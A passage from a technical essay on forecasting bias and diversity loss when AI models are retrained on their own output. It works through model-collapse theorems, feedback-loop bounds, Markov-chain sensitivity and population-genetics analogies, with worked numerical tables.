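Sun and colleagues tested Phi and Llama models with three to four billion parameters, mostly on mathematics problems. They say in their abstract that the theory can predict a model's final ability from the first few epochs (rounds of training). But in their main test, they fit exponential curves to all ten epochs. The curves for Phi-4-mini account for more than 90% of the variation in the measurements. These fits show that an exponential describes the data well, but they aren't forecasts, because they include the later epochs. Sun and colleagues don't report fitting curves to the early epochs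 alone and comparing the predictions with later results.

Sun and colleagues also tested a prediction about adding answers from a stronger model. The theory implies that the total number of added answers matters but their timing hardly does. They gave the models 3,000 answers from DeepSeek-V3, either all in the first epoch, spread over eight epochs, or all in the eighth. The prediction held closely for Phi-4-mini, whose accuracy on the Math dataset after 12 epochs was between 45.8% and 46.6% under all three schedules. It held roughly for Llama-3.2-3B, whose accuracy ranged from 51.3% to 53.5%, with the late schedule lowest.

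Sun and colleagues also checked for hidden memory by testing whether the previous gap helps to predict the next change once the present gap is known. It helped significantly in only one of 16 tests, about what chance would produce. But each test used few checkpoints and could easily miss a modest effect, so the results are not the statistical proof they claim that the process has no memory.

The biggest weakness is the choice of score, because lower uncertainty doesn't always mean higher accuracy. For most models, accuracy rose as uncertainty fell. But when Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-3-mini trained on the Math dataset, both fell together after several epochs. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from wrong answers to which they gave high probabilities. An exponential still fitted the uncertainty curves well, so a developer could have forecast the uncertainty correctly and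 been wrong about whether the model was improving.

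## Bounding drift in retraining loops that still receive human data

The fixed-point formula a/(1 − b) is hard to use when the forecaster has to estimate the slope b. In a retraining loop that still receives human data, the developer partly controls the slope by choosing how much of each generation's data comes from people. The forecaster can then use the error measured in the first generation to bound all later drift.

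Suppose each generation trains on m new samples from people and k samples from the previous model. The bias is the difference between some measure of the model's output, such as the share of answers without a caveat, and the same measure of the human data. The human samples have no bias, so the mixed training data have a fraction k/(m + k) of the previous model's bias. If training adds at most δ to whatever bias is already in the data, the bias B(t) at generation t obeys

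B(t+1) ≤ δ + k/(m + k) × B(t).

Treating this as an equation and setting B(t+1) equal to B(t) gives δ(m + k)/m, which is δ divided by the human-data share. The drift of a loop that starts from human data can approach this value but not exceed it. The table uses δ = 0.02.

| Human-data share | Cap on the bias | Generations to close half the gap to the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 3 |
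| 10% | 0.20 | 7 |
| 1% | 2.00 | 69 |

The last cap is useless if the measure is a share, because a share can't change by more than 1. With no human data, the bias can grow by 0.02 every generation, and the formula gives no cap. Even a useful cap is not a forecast of where the bias will end up, because training may add less than δ or push the bias up in one generation and down in the next.

### Taori and Hashimoto's theorem

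In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) proved a version of this bound for loops that keep all their old data. Their example is a photo-tagging model. Some people tag their photos by hand, others post the model's tags, and the developer later trains a new model on everything online. Each generation adds m human-labelled and k model-labelled examples to the training data. The model affects only the labels, and the kinds of photos people take stay the same.

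The theorem requires a property called uniform faithfulness. A training procedure has this property, with error δ, if its models have nearly the same average bias as their training data, however those data are labelled. In symbols, for every distribution Q of inputs x and labels y that has the usual mix of inputs,

| E[φ(x, y) − φ(x, f(x))] | ≤ δ,

where φ is the bias measure and f is a model trained on n examples from Q. The average covers many possible training sets, so a single run can exceed δ by chance.

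If this error does not grow as the dataset grows, the expected bias never exceeds δ(m + k)/m in any generation, where δ is the error at the initial dataset size. The cap is the same as in the simple case, but a growing pool approaches it much more slowly. If the pool holds n(t) examples at generation t, its own bias P(t) obeys

P(t) ≤ (1 − m/n(t)) × P(t−1) + (k/n(t)) × δ.

This levels off at δk/m, and the model trained on the pool can add one more δ. Each generation closes a fraction m/n(t) of the remaining gap, and that fraction shrinks as the pool grows. If a pool starts with 50,000 human examples and gains 1,000 human and 4,000 model-labelled ones per generation, the permanent cap is 5δ, but the bound is only about 2.5δ after 90 generations. It would take roughly 340,000 generations to reach 4.5δ. A forecaster should therefore use the theorem's bound for the number of generations the loop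 will realistically run, rather than the permanent cap.

Whether a model is faithful depends largely on how it chooses its outputs. Suppose two thirds of the healthcare workers in a set of photos are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes them. A model that always picks the most likely label labels all of them nurses, overstating the share of nurses by 33 percentage points, while a model that samples its labels gives two thirds of them that label and adds no bias. The same is true of Bayesian learners, which preserve the proportions of a mixture when they sample and exaggerate the majority when they maximise.

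Image classifiers normally pick the most likely label, but Taori and Hashimoto argue that they can still behave like samplers. They rely on distributional generalization, the conjecture that if a classifier fits its training data almost perfectly, it reproduces the mix of labels within groups of images that it can't tell apart.

### Three experiments

The first experiment used CIFAR-5m, a large set of small synthetic images. Dogs made up half of the training set. Over 90 generations, the share of images the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when 80% of new labels came from the model, and by 0.3 points when half did. Both results were well below the bound.

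The gap arises partly because the model's error shrank as the pool grew, while the bound assumes constant error. Taori and Hashimoto therefore ran a harsher test in which every generation trained on a random subset no larger than the initial dataset. The bias grew more and came closer to the bound but did not exceed it. In a variant with fewer dogs, the first error was so small that random variation between runs pushed the bias above the bound.

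The second experiment used imSitu, a set of photos in which the model identifies an activity and the people and objects involved. Taori and Hashimoto selected activities for which 60% to 80% of the human labels were female. In the third experiment, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completed sentences from a dataset with many toxic examples. Taori and Hashimoto measured the share of toxic completions and the average number of quotation marks, which tended to accumulate in repetitive text.

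The experiments generated text with nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the most probable ones, and with beam search, which looks for the most probable completion as a whole. The table shows runs in which 80% of new data came from the model. The bounds come from applying the theorem to the rounded averages for the human data and the first model.

| Measure | Human data | First model | Bound at last generation | Observed at last generation |
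|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female labels | 70% | 90% | above 100% | 97% |
| Toxicity, nucleus sampling | 23% | 14.5% | no lower than 6% | 14.5% |
| Toxicity, beam search | 23% | 14.5% | no lower than 6% | 11.5% |
| Quotation marks, nucleus sampling | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks, beam search | 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 5.7 |

The image runs lasted 16 generations and the text runs 13. For gender, Taori and Hashimoto note that the bound reached 100% and the observed share came close to it. This supports the bound less than it seems to, because a bound that high allows any result. The bound correctly indicated that the loop might be unstable, but it could not have shown that the share would reach 97% rather than stay at 90%.

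The choice of measure also mattered. For activities with mostly male labels, the female share fell from 31% in the human data to below 10%. A forecaster who tracked the female share across all photos would have seen this fall and the rise for other activities partly cancel out.

Under beam search, toxicity fell by only three percentage points, even though the first model was far from the human data. In an earlier version of the paper, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) suggest that feedback made later models less toxic, but that the larger dataset partly offset this by helping them match the data's higher toxicity.

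Beam search exceeded the bound for quotation marks. Taori and Hashimoto say this is unsurprising, because beam search neither samples nor meets the conditions of the conjecture about classifiers. They then trained the model for five times as long so that it would fit its training data almost perfectly and behave more like a sampler. The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but the completions became less coherent, and the share of their five-token sequences that also appeared in the training data rose from 11% to 25%.

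### An error measured only on the first dataset

The theorem needs an error δ that holds for every labelling of the data, but Taori and Hashimoto measured it only for the first model, which trained on human labels. They acknowledge that this measurement can only underestimate the required δ. The proof uses δ only for datasets that the loop reaches, but those datasets increasingly differ from the first one.

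Suppose 20% of each generation's training data comes from people and the rest from the previous model, and training adds a bias of 0.02 plus g times the bias already in the data. The first model, trained only on unbiased human data, has a bias of 0.02 whatever g is, so measuring it always gives a cap of 0.02/0.2 = 0.10. But the long-run bias depends on g and equals 0.02/(1 − 0.8(1 + g)).

| Growth of the error with bias (g) | Error on human data | Cap from the first generation | Long-run bias |
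|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.10 | no limit |

The theorem still holds in the second row. Near the end state the error has grown to 0.033, and dividing that by 0.2 gives the correct 0.17. The mistake is to use the error on human data instead. Something similar probably happened with beam search, where the model may have added more quotation marks once its training data contained many of them.

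The developer can check for this without running the loop. They train models on several datasets with deliberately skewed labels, measure the error on each, and use the largest error. This still requires only one generation of measurement, and it also gives an estimate of g. The skewed datasets should extend at least as far as the cap. If the error keeps rising toward the edge of that range, the cap is unreliable.

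The theorem also assumes that human data do not change, that the share of model output stays constant, and that people post all of that output, not just the results they like. In the experiments, each model started from scratch or from the same pretrained weights. If each model instead inherited the previous model's weights, the error could differ at each generation even if the data stayed the same.

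### Contraction conditions

A retraining rule is a contraction if one generation always reduces the distance between any two starting models to at most c times what it was, for some fixed c below 1. If the first generation moves the model a distance D, the second moves it at most cD, the third at most c²D, and so on, so the total drift is at most D/(1 − c). The cap of δ(m + k)/m is the case in which c is k/(m + k). In the example with g, c is 0.8(1 + g), which reaches 1 when g is 0.25.

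*Performative Prediction* (2020) studies retraining when a model's predictions change the data it later learns from, as when a lender's credit scores affect who repays a loan. A stable point is a model that already fits the data it causes as well as possible, so retraining leaves it unchanged. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, restates the main theorem: repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

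ε < γ/β.

ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β how strongly the training gradient responds to changes in the data or the model, and γ how sharply the training loss curves upward around its minimum. The contraction factor is εβ/γ. For example, if ε is 0.3 and β is twice γ, the factor is 0.6, so each generation reduces the distance to the stable point by at least 40%.

The theorem gives no guarantee if the loss lacks this curvature or changes too abruptly, or if the data respond too strongly to the model. The losses of large neural networks generally lack this curvature, so a developer cannot insert three measured numbers into the theorem and trust the result. A stable point is also not necessarily a good one, because another model might perform better on the data that it would itself give rise to.

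*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from several earlier generations converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone.

*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) gives a condition for loops that mix model output with a fixed set of real data:

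λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2.

Here λ is the ratio of model output to real data, and ε is the distance between the real data and the best model that could be trained on them. L measures how much the curvature of the training objective varies between data points, and α measures its curvature around that best model. With a perfect first model, ε is zero and λ must be below one half, so more than two thirds of the data must be real. If Lε/α is 0.5, the required share rises to three quarters.

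This result holds even if the loop reuses the original human data instead of adding new data, but it applies only to models that start near the fixed point. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop with less real data may still be stable.

### Random errors when data replace or accumulate

The caps so far hold even if all the errors push in the same direction. Random errors partly cancel out, so a loop that keeps the original data can remain stable with no new human data. Linear regression shows this exactly. Each generation fits a linear formula with d inputs to T data points, then uses it to produce labels for the next generation, adding random noise of variance σ² to them.

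Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, calculated the error when each generation's data replace the last. It rises by the same amount every time, so after n generations the expected squared error is

n × σ²d/(T − d − 1).

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* derives the result for accumulating data. The newest batch makes up 1/i of the pool at generation i, so its noise shifts the model by only 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total is

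(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²d/(T − d − 1),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first generation's error. In between is a loop that discards all old data but generates i times as many points at generation i. Its error grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which has no upper limit but rises slowly. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first generation's.

| Generation | Replace | Replace with ever larger batches | Accumulate |
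|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 50 | 50 | 4.5 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The factor of π²/6 applies only to random errors. If every model instead adds the same bias δ, the biases add up in the pool without cancelling. With no new human data, Taori and Hashimoto's recursion then gives a bias of δ(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is 4.5δ after 50 generations and keeps growing. A developer who finds an error in the first generation therefore needs to know whether it is random or systematic. Training several models on the same kind of data will show this, because only a systematic error will appear in all of them.

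Tests on image and molecule generators only partly match the regression results. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* reports that the error of a variational autoencoder (a type of image generator) trained on faces kept rising even when data accumulated, though much more slowly than under replacement. The faces also lost details such as glasses. A systematic preference for simpler faces could explain this, but the experiment did not test that. For a model that generates molecular structures, the error stayed roughly constant when data accumulated. Under replacement, it jumped in the first generation trained on model output and then changed little. Multiplying that first jump by the number of generations would therefore have greatly overestimated the total increase in error.

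Dohmatob and colleagues also found a case in which measurements of the first generation cannot predict later drift. Suppose there is no noise, but each generation has only half as many data points as input variables. The first model then recovers only half of the signal, measured by its squared size, and its error is exactly the same whether later generations label the same data points or new ones. If they label the same points, nothing more is lost, but if they label new ones, each generation loses half of what is left, and only 0.1% of the signal remains after ten generations.

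These results describe a single model learning from its own output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) extends the regression analysis to several models that train on one another's output. If the models are about equally good, only a model's position in the network of who learns from whom determines whether its error grows without limit relative to training on real data. If one model is much worse, it can ruin any model that learns from it, whatever the network looks like. A developer who trains on other companies' output therefore needs to know about those companies' data as well.

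### The limit for diffusion models

In some loops, the forecaster can replace the cap with an exact end state. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, found one for diffusion models. These models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. The last steps are numerically unstable, so in practice the process stops just before the end and leaves a little noise. Even a perfectly trained model therefore produces a slightly blurred version of the distribution it learned.

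In this loop, a share h of each generation's data is new human data and the rest comes from the latest model. The loop has only one limit, in which a fraction h of the output has gone through the blurring once, h(1 − h) twice, h(1 − h)² three times, and so on.

Khelifa and colleagues then split the distribution into features, from coarse ones such as its average to fine ones such as separate peaks. Each generation keeps a fixed fraction r of a feature's strength, and r is smaller for finer features. If a(t) is the strength relative to the human data, then

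a(t+1) = r × (h + (1 − h) × a(t)).

Solving for the value that stays the same gives a long-run loss of

ℓ/(h + (1 − h)ℓ),

where ℓ = 1 − r is the loss in the first generation.

| Lost in the first generation | Lost in the long run, half human data | Lost in the long run, one-tenth human data |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 40% | 57% | 87% |

This forecasts the end state from one generation of measurements. It almost equals the simple cap of ℓ/h when losses are small, but is much lower when they are large, because the loop also blurs the damage it inherits. With one-tenth human data and a 40% loss, the simple cap is a meaningless 400%.

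A real model also makes errors in learning and sampling. If these errors never exceed δ in any generation, the loop eventually stays within δ/(1 − κ) of the ideal limit, where κ = √(1 − h) × e^(−t₀/2) and t₀ is the time at which noise removal stops. With one-tenth human data (h = 0.1) and a very small t₀, the bound is about 19δ. The assumption that later errors also stay within δ is again the weak one, because measuring the first generation reveals only the first error.

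The formula for the ideal limit also predicted the wrong change in image texture in a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos. Khelifa and colleagues ran eight generations with human-data shares from 10% to 90%. The models approached the predicted limit faster when the share was higher and then stayed a similar distance from it. Leftover noise should have made the images grainier, but they lost fine detail instead, which Khelifa and colleagues attribute to errors in the trained model.

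They also show that the developer can remove the blurring by stopping closer to the end in each generation. If the stopping time shrinks to zero, a loop without other errors returns to the human distribution. But the rule then changes every generation, so the limit calculated from the first generation no longer applies.

### When the error shrinks as data accumulate

A fixed δ is pessimistic if the model keeps improving as its dataset grows. The theorem by Wang and colleagues on contaminated training, in which human and synthetic batches both join a growing pool, allows for this. Suppose a method trained on n clean samples has an error that falls at least as fast as n^(−p). In the contaminated loop, the distance from the human distribution then falls roughly as

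t^(−min(p, h)),

where t is the generation number and h is the human-data share. If h is above p, contamination does not slow the rate at all. If h is below p, the supply of human data sets the rate.

The exponent h also follows from the growing pool in Taori and Hashimoto's theorem. Late in the loop, the pool contains about t batches, and the human data in each new batch dilute the old bias by a fraction of about h/t, so over many generations the bias falls as t^(−h). With p = 0.5 and mostly human data, halving the distance takes four times as many generations. With one-tenth human data, it takes 1,024 times as many, so the loop converges, but far too slowly for the end state to be much use in predicting generation 50.

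If the human data start out biased and people gradually correct them, the speed of correction sets a third limit on the rate. Correcting the data quickly therefore helps little if the share of human data is small.

Wang and colleagues simulated the loop for 2,000 generations with three simple generators, and the rates broadly matched the theory. They also trained a diffusion model on handwritten digits for 300 generations. The images improved steadily when each batch contained some real digits and collapsed when it contained none. This experiment tested a somewhat different loop, because each model started from the previous model's weights and trained only on the newest batch instead of the whole pool.

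The theorem gives a rate but not the constant in front of it, so it can't predict the size of the error at a particular generation. It also assumes that one constant and one value of p hold for every distribution in a broad class, which a measurement on the first dataset can't establish. Wang and colleagues note that their assumptions do not directly cover training by likelihood or cross-entropy, which is how developers normally pretrain language models.

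## How small per-generation effects and sampling errors mislead

Every forecast and bound so far depends on numbers from one generation, which a developer can only estimate from a finite sample. A sampling error that seems negligible after one generation can lead to a very different predicted end state. A real effect can also be too small to detect in one generation and still determine the loop's actual end state.

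### Rare transitions

In the two-state example, a loop that has lost its caveat (state B) regains it with probability q = 0.005. Suppose a developer starts 200 loops in B and one of them returns to A. The estimate of 1/200 equals the true value, but the 95% interval for q runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028. Even if the developer knows that p, the probability of moving from A to B, is exactly 0.02, the predicted long-run share in B could be from 42% to 99%.

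Other developers who ran the same experiment would often see a different number of returns and make a different forecast.

| Returns seen in 200 runs | Chance of this result | Estimate of q | Predicted share in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.005 | 80% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.010 | 67% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.015 | 57% |

More than a third of them would see no returns and might conclude that B is absorbing. If an event doesn't happen in n runs, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Here that is 0.015, so seeing no returns is compatible with a long-run share in B of only 57%.

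Mathematicians have worked out how far an error in the transition matrix can shift the stationary distribution. Write P for the true matrix and π for its stationary distribution, P̃ and π̃ for the estimates, and E for the difference P − P̃. Kirkland, Neumann and Sze (2008), in *On Optimal Condition Numbers For Markov Chains*, restate the exact relationship that Schweitzer found in 1968:

π − π̃ = π̃EZ.

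Z, the chain's fundamental matrix, adds up the effects of a disturbance over all later generations. In the two-state chain, if only q is wrong, the formula reduces to

error in B's share = error in q × predicted share in B / (p + q).

If the developer estimates q as 0.0025, the predicted share in B is 88.9%. The error is 0.0025 × 0.889/0.025, or 8.9 percentage points, where the denominator is the spectral gap.

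Slow mixing makes such errors worse because they have more time to build up. In each generation, the wrong matrix sends slightly too few loops back to A. Only 2.5% of that shortfall fades in the next generation, so the shortfalls accumulate to 40 times what one generation adds. If p and q were both ten times larger, the true long-run share would still be 80%, but the same error of 0.0025 in q would shift it by less than one point. *Sensitivity of the Stationary Distribution of a Markov Chain* (Meyer, 1994) describes the general result that some stationary probabilities are sensitive to small changes in the matrix when the second eigenvalue is close to 1.

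Cho and Meyer's bound, from *Markov chain sensitivity measured by mean first passage times* (2001), expresses the same idea in generations:

|π(j) − π̃(j)| / π(j) ≤ ½ × ‖E‖ × (longest average time to reach state j).

Here ‖E‖ is the largest sum of absolute errors in any row of the matrix. In the example, both entries in B's row are off by 0.0025, so ‖E‖ is 0.005. A loop takes 200 generations on average to get from B to A, so the estimate of A's share can be off by at most 50% of the true share. The developer predicts 11.1% instead of 20%, which is an error of 44%. A developer who doesn't know q has to calculate the average time from an estimate of q. If that estimate is too high, the bound will be too small, so it is safer to use the lowest plausible q.

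Kirkland and colleagues compare eight such measures of sensitivity. Seneta's is easy to compute and equals 1/(1 − τ), where τ is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows of the matrix. In the two-state example, τ is 0.975 and the measure is again 40. If two states have no possible next state in common, τ is 1 and the measure gives no bound. *Sensitivity and convergence of uniformly ergodic Markov chains* derives bounds from the transition probabilities over several generations, which helps when two states can reach a common state only after a few generations.

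### Which transitions need the most data

A single measure of sensitivity treats all errors of the same size alike. Thiede, Van Koten and Weare (2014), in *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains*, show that errors in some entries of the matrix matter far more than errors in others. For the transition from state i to state j, they calculate the probability that a loop starting in i reaches j before it returns to i. For small errors, the relative change in any state's share, per unit of error in the entry, is at most one divided by that probability. The largest such change is at least half of that limit.

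In the two-state example, the limits are 50 for p and 200 for q, and the largest changes are 40 and 160, so a small error in q can matter up to four times as much as the same error in p. But suppose loops can also get from B to A through a third state, C. They move from B to C with probability 0.3, and from C half go to A and half return to B. Leaving out a direct route from B to A with probability 0.001 then changes every state's share by less than 1% of its value.

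Relative errors in the transition probabilities are often more informative than absolute ones. Thiede and colleagues cite an older theorem that applies when the estimated and true matrices have zeros in the same places. If every estimated transition probability between different states is within a factor of r of the truth, every long-run share is within a factor of r^L, where L is the number of states. With two states and r = 1.1, the shares are within a factor of 1.21. Rare transitions are troublesome because they have the largest relative errors, and because missing one altogether puts a zero in the wrong place, so the theorem no longer applies.

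The developer also has to decide which kind of error in the forecast matters. Ipsen and Meyer (1994), in *Uniform Stability of Markov Chains*, give a three-state chain in which a small change to the transition matrix makes the rarest state about 10,000 times more common. Its share changes by no more than about 0.01 percentage points, and the shares of the other two states barely change. A forecast with this error would describe the model's usual behaviour very well, but it would be terrible if the rare state were a dangerous failure, because it would get the frequency of that failure wrong by a factor of about 10,000.

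### Random change with an average of zero

Even if a developer measures every rate perfectly, the average change in one generation can be misleading. Suppose each model trains on n samples from the previous one and reproduces their frequencies exactly. If a word has frequency x, its count in the next training set follows a binomial distribution with mean nx, so the average change in its frequency is zero. But if the word happens not to appear in that set at all, no later model can produce it.

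Geneticists call this the Wright-Fisher model. Each generation of a population is a random sample of the one before, and rare gene variants disappear by chance although nothing selects against them. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that a simple word-frequency model matches it exactly when new text replaces the whole corpus. A word with frequency x is missing from a batch of M words with probability (1 − x)^M. If a word makes up one in 1,000 of the text and each batch has 1,000 words, 37% of loops lose it in the first generation. In the other 63%, its frequency rises to an average of 1.58 times the original, so the average across all loops is unchanged.

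Diversity nevertheless shrinks at a predictable rate. Define it as the probability that two random draws from the model differ. Two draws from the next model trace back to the same training sample with probability 1/n, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they trace back to two independent draws from the present model, which differ as often as before. Therefore

H(t+1) = (1 − 1/n) × H(t),

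where H is diversity. With 100 samples per generation, 61% of the original diversity remains after 50 generations, on average. With 1,000 samples, 95% remains. The two-state example had a spectral gap of 0.025, while here diversity decays by only 0.001 per generation with 1,000 samples, so the process is slow. It still ends with a single word that makes up all of the text, and each word's chance of being that word equals its original frequency.

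In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) calculated how long a word survives, which depends on how many times it appears in the original data. The table applies their formula to words that make up a tiny share of a very large training set.

| Copies in the original data | Still present after 1 generation | After 10 | After 50 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
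| 1 | 63% | 16% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 32% | 4% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% | 33% |

A word with ten copies will almost certainly still be there after one generation, but two thirds of loops lose it by generation 50. Suresh and colleagues also generated a million words per generation from models trained on Wikipedia text. Their bounds on the number of surviving words held even for models that take several preceding words into account, although the proof doesn't cover such models.

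Riis adds that a language model can lose a phrase while keeping every word in it. In a test on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, a model that predicts each word from the previous two gradually lost rare word pairs. It then had to predict from less context, and its text became more generic.

### The refitted bell curve

The bell curve from the opening section narrows to a point for the same reason. Suresh and colleagues refit it with the standard unbiased estimate of the variance, which is correct on average, so each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor whose average is 1. But over many generations these factors multiply, and a factor below 1 outweighs one equally far above 1. For instance, 1.5 and 0.5 average 1, but their product is 0.75.

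| Samples per generation | Average variance at any generation | Typical variance after 50 generations | Typical variance after 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0.3% | practically zero |
| 100 | 100% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 95% | 61% |

The average variance stays at 100% of its starting value because the variance becomes enormous in a few loops and shrinks in nearly all the others. A developer who averaged the variance over enough loops would find no change. Averaging the logarithm of the variance instead shows a decline of about 1/n per generation.

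Suresh and colleagues prove that the probability of the standard deviation being above a level ε after k generations is at most

(σ₀/ε) × exp(−k/(4n − 1)),

where σ₀ is the starting standard deviation. With 100 samples per generation, this guarantees that at least 95% of loops have lost nine tenths of their standard deviation after about 2,100 generations. A typical loop gets there after about 450, so the bound gives the right scale but is too loose for a forecast.

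In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) use both of these cases to explain model collapse. In early collapse, the model loses rare events, and in late collapse, its output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data. They prove that both loops eventually lose all their variety, even as the refitted bell curve's expected squared distance from the original grows without limit.

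Suresh and colleagues show that the centre of the curve settles at a finite value in each loop, which is compatible with that second result. With n samples per generation, the squared movement of the centre, averaged across loops, grows by σ₀²/n per generation, but rare loops with an enormous variance account for most of the later growth.

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three kinds of error: finite samples, models that cannot represent the data, and imperfect training. The Wright-Fisher model includes only the first. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, measured how far trained networks depart from this model. Networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than the model predicts. An image generator favoured its most common outputs and lost diversity faster. When it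 was trained only on its own images of handwritten digits, the number of kinds of digit it produced fell from 30 to one within 15 generations.

An average score can improve while diversity falls. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, retrained GPT-2 in a loop and measured its perplexity on real text, where lower is better. Perplexity improved from 30.9 to 23.0 over two generations, then rose to 208 by generation 10. The entropy of the model's predictions fell in every generation. A forecast based on the first change in perplexity would have wrongly predicted long-run improvement.

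### Effects smaller than the noise

Sampling noise can also hide a consistent bias. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 answers per generation, half with a caveat and half without, and a filter is 1.005 times as likely to choose an answer without a caveat as one with it. Riis calls this kind of effect "selection" to distinguish it from random drift.

If x is the share of answers without a caveat and s is the advantage, the expected change in one generation is about s × x(1 − x). With s = 0.005 and x = 0.5, this is 0.00125, or an eighth of a percentage point. The random error from drawing 1,000 samples has a standard deviation of √(0.25/1,000), or 0.0158, which is more than 12 times the expected change.

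The noise changes direction from one generation to the next, but the push does not. A formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura gives the probability that the favoured variant eventually takes over. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* uses the version that applies here, for a variant that starts at 50%:

(1 − e^(−Ns)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)),

where N is the number of samples per generation. With N = 1,000 and s = 0.005, the result is 99.3%.

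To detect the push, the developer needs a sample large enough that 0.00125 is two standard errors. For a variant at 50%, this takes 16/s² samples, or 640,000 when s is 0.005. The table uses N = 1,000.

| Advantage (s) | Expected rise in one generation | Chance of taking over | Samples needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.0125 points | 62% | 64 million |
| 0.1% | 0.025 points | 73% | 16 million |
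| 0.5% | 0.125 points | 99.3% | 640,000 |
| 2% | 0.5 points | nearly 100% | 40,000 |

Even with 640,000 samples, the measured shift would fall below two standard errors about half the time. Detecting it in 80% of experiments takes about 1.3 million samples. A developer who draws 1,000 samples and sees no change can rule out only advantages larger than about 13%. Tracking more properties doesn't help, because about five of every 100 properties that aren't changing will appear to change at the two-standard-error level.

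If the advantage comes from a filter, the developer can generate all 640,000 answers with one model and count which ones the filter keeps. If it comes from training, the developer would need about 640 retrained models, each trained on its own 1,000 samples, because each model counts as only one transition.

The favoured variant also takes over slowly. Without noise, it would need about 920 generations to rise from 50% to 99%. By generation 50 its expected share is only 56%, and noise has built up to a standard deviation of about 11 points, so it is ahead in about 71% of loops. The accumulated push exceeds the accumulated noise from around generation 160, because the push grows in proportion to the number of generations and the noise to its square root. A forecast of 99% is therefore right for the end state but would be badly overconfident for generation 50.

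A small advantage is more likely to win when the training set is larger. The same 0.5% advantage wins only 62% of the time with 100 samples per generation, but almost always with 10,000. *Cancer Evolution* describes the same pattern in cells, with selection dominating in large populations and chance in small ones. A developer who enlarges the training set to reduce random loss of diversity therefore also makes the filter's slight preferences more likely to determine the outcome.

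### Several regions that loops rarely leave

The analysis so far assumes that a variant never returns once it disappears. If models occasionally reintroduce it, no state is absorbing. *Optimal control and the dynamics of ancestral lineages* describes how the population switches between two uniform states when reintroduction is rare. If new variants arise equally often in both directions, switches toward the favoured variant are e^(2Ns) times as frequent as switches away from it. For s = 0.005, this ratio is about 22,000 when N = 1,000 but only 2.7 when N = 100.

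When a loop rarely moves between two regions, its long-run behavior depends on the ratio between two tiny exit rates. Suppose it leaves region A with probability 0.00001 per generation and region B with probability 0.000001. In the long run it spends 91% of its time in B, or in A if the rates are swapped. A developer who starts 10,000 runs in each region and measures one generation has a 90% chance of seeing no exits, in which case they can't tell which region the loop favors. Smoothing doesn't help, because adding 0.001 to both rates makes the forecast an almost even split.

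Economists predict which state will prevail in such cases by comparing how many unlikely events it takes to leave each one. Young (1993) and Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) started this work on stochastic stability, and *Interactive Alignment* (2026) applies it to populations of AI agents. The method assumes a finite population in which each agent makes a mistake with a small probability ε. It first computes the stationary distribution, then lets ε shrink toward zero. A state is stochastically stable if its share of that distribution does not also shrink to zero.

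*Long-run behavior of games with many players* describes how Kandori, Mailath and Rob combine selection, which spreads whichever strategy currently does better, with rare mutations that can go against it. Suppose ten agents each follow one of two conventions, and convention A does better once at least four of them use it. If everyone uses B, four agents have to switch by mistake in the same generation for A to take over, while seven have to switch for B to take over when everyone uses A. With a 1% chance of a mistake per agent, the first event has a probability of about 2 in a million per generation and the second about 1 in a trillion. In the long run, the population therefore spends nearly all its time at A.

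A one-generation test would miss this. If the developer made one, two or three agents switch, the population would return to its old convention from either starting point, so both starting points would look equally stable. *Interactive Alignment* likewise warns that a population can repel every small invasion and still be vulnerable to a rare series of mutations.

Players don't always end up at the outcome that is best for all of them. *Stochastic stability in three-player games* analyses three hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while each can catch a hare alone. The hunters end up with hares because leaving the all-hare state takes three mutations, while leaving the all-stag state takes one.

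With more than two regions, knowing which one is hardest to leave isn't enough. The table gives a made-up example of how many simultaneous mistakes it takes to move between three regions.

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 5 |
| B | 1 | – | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | – |

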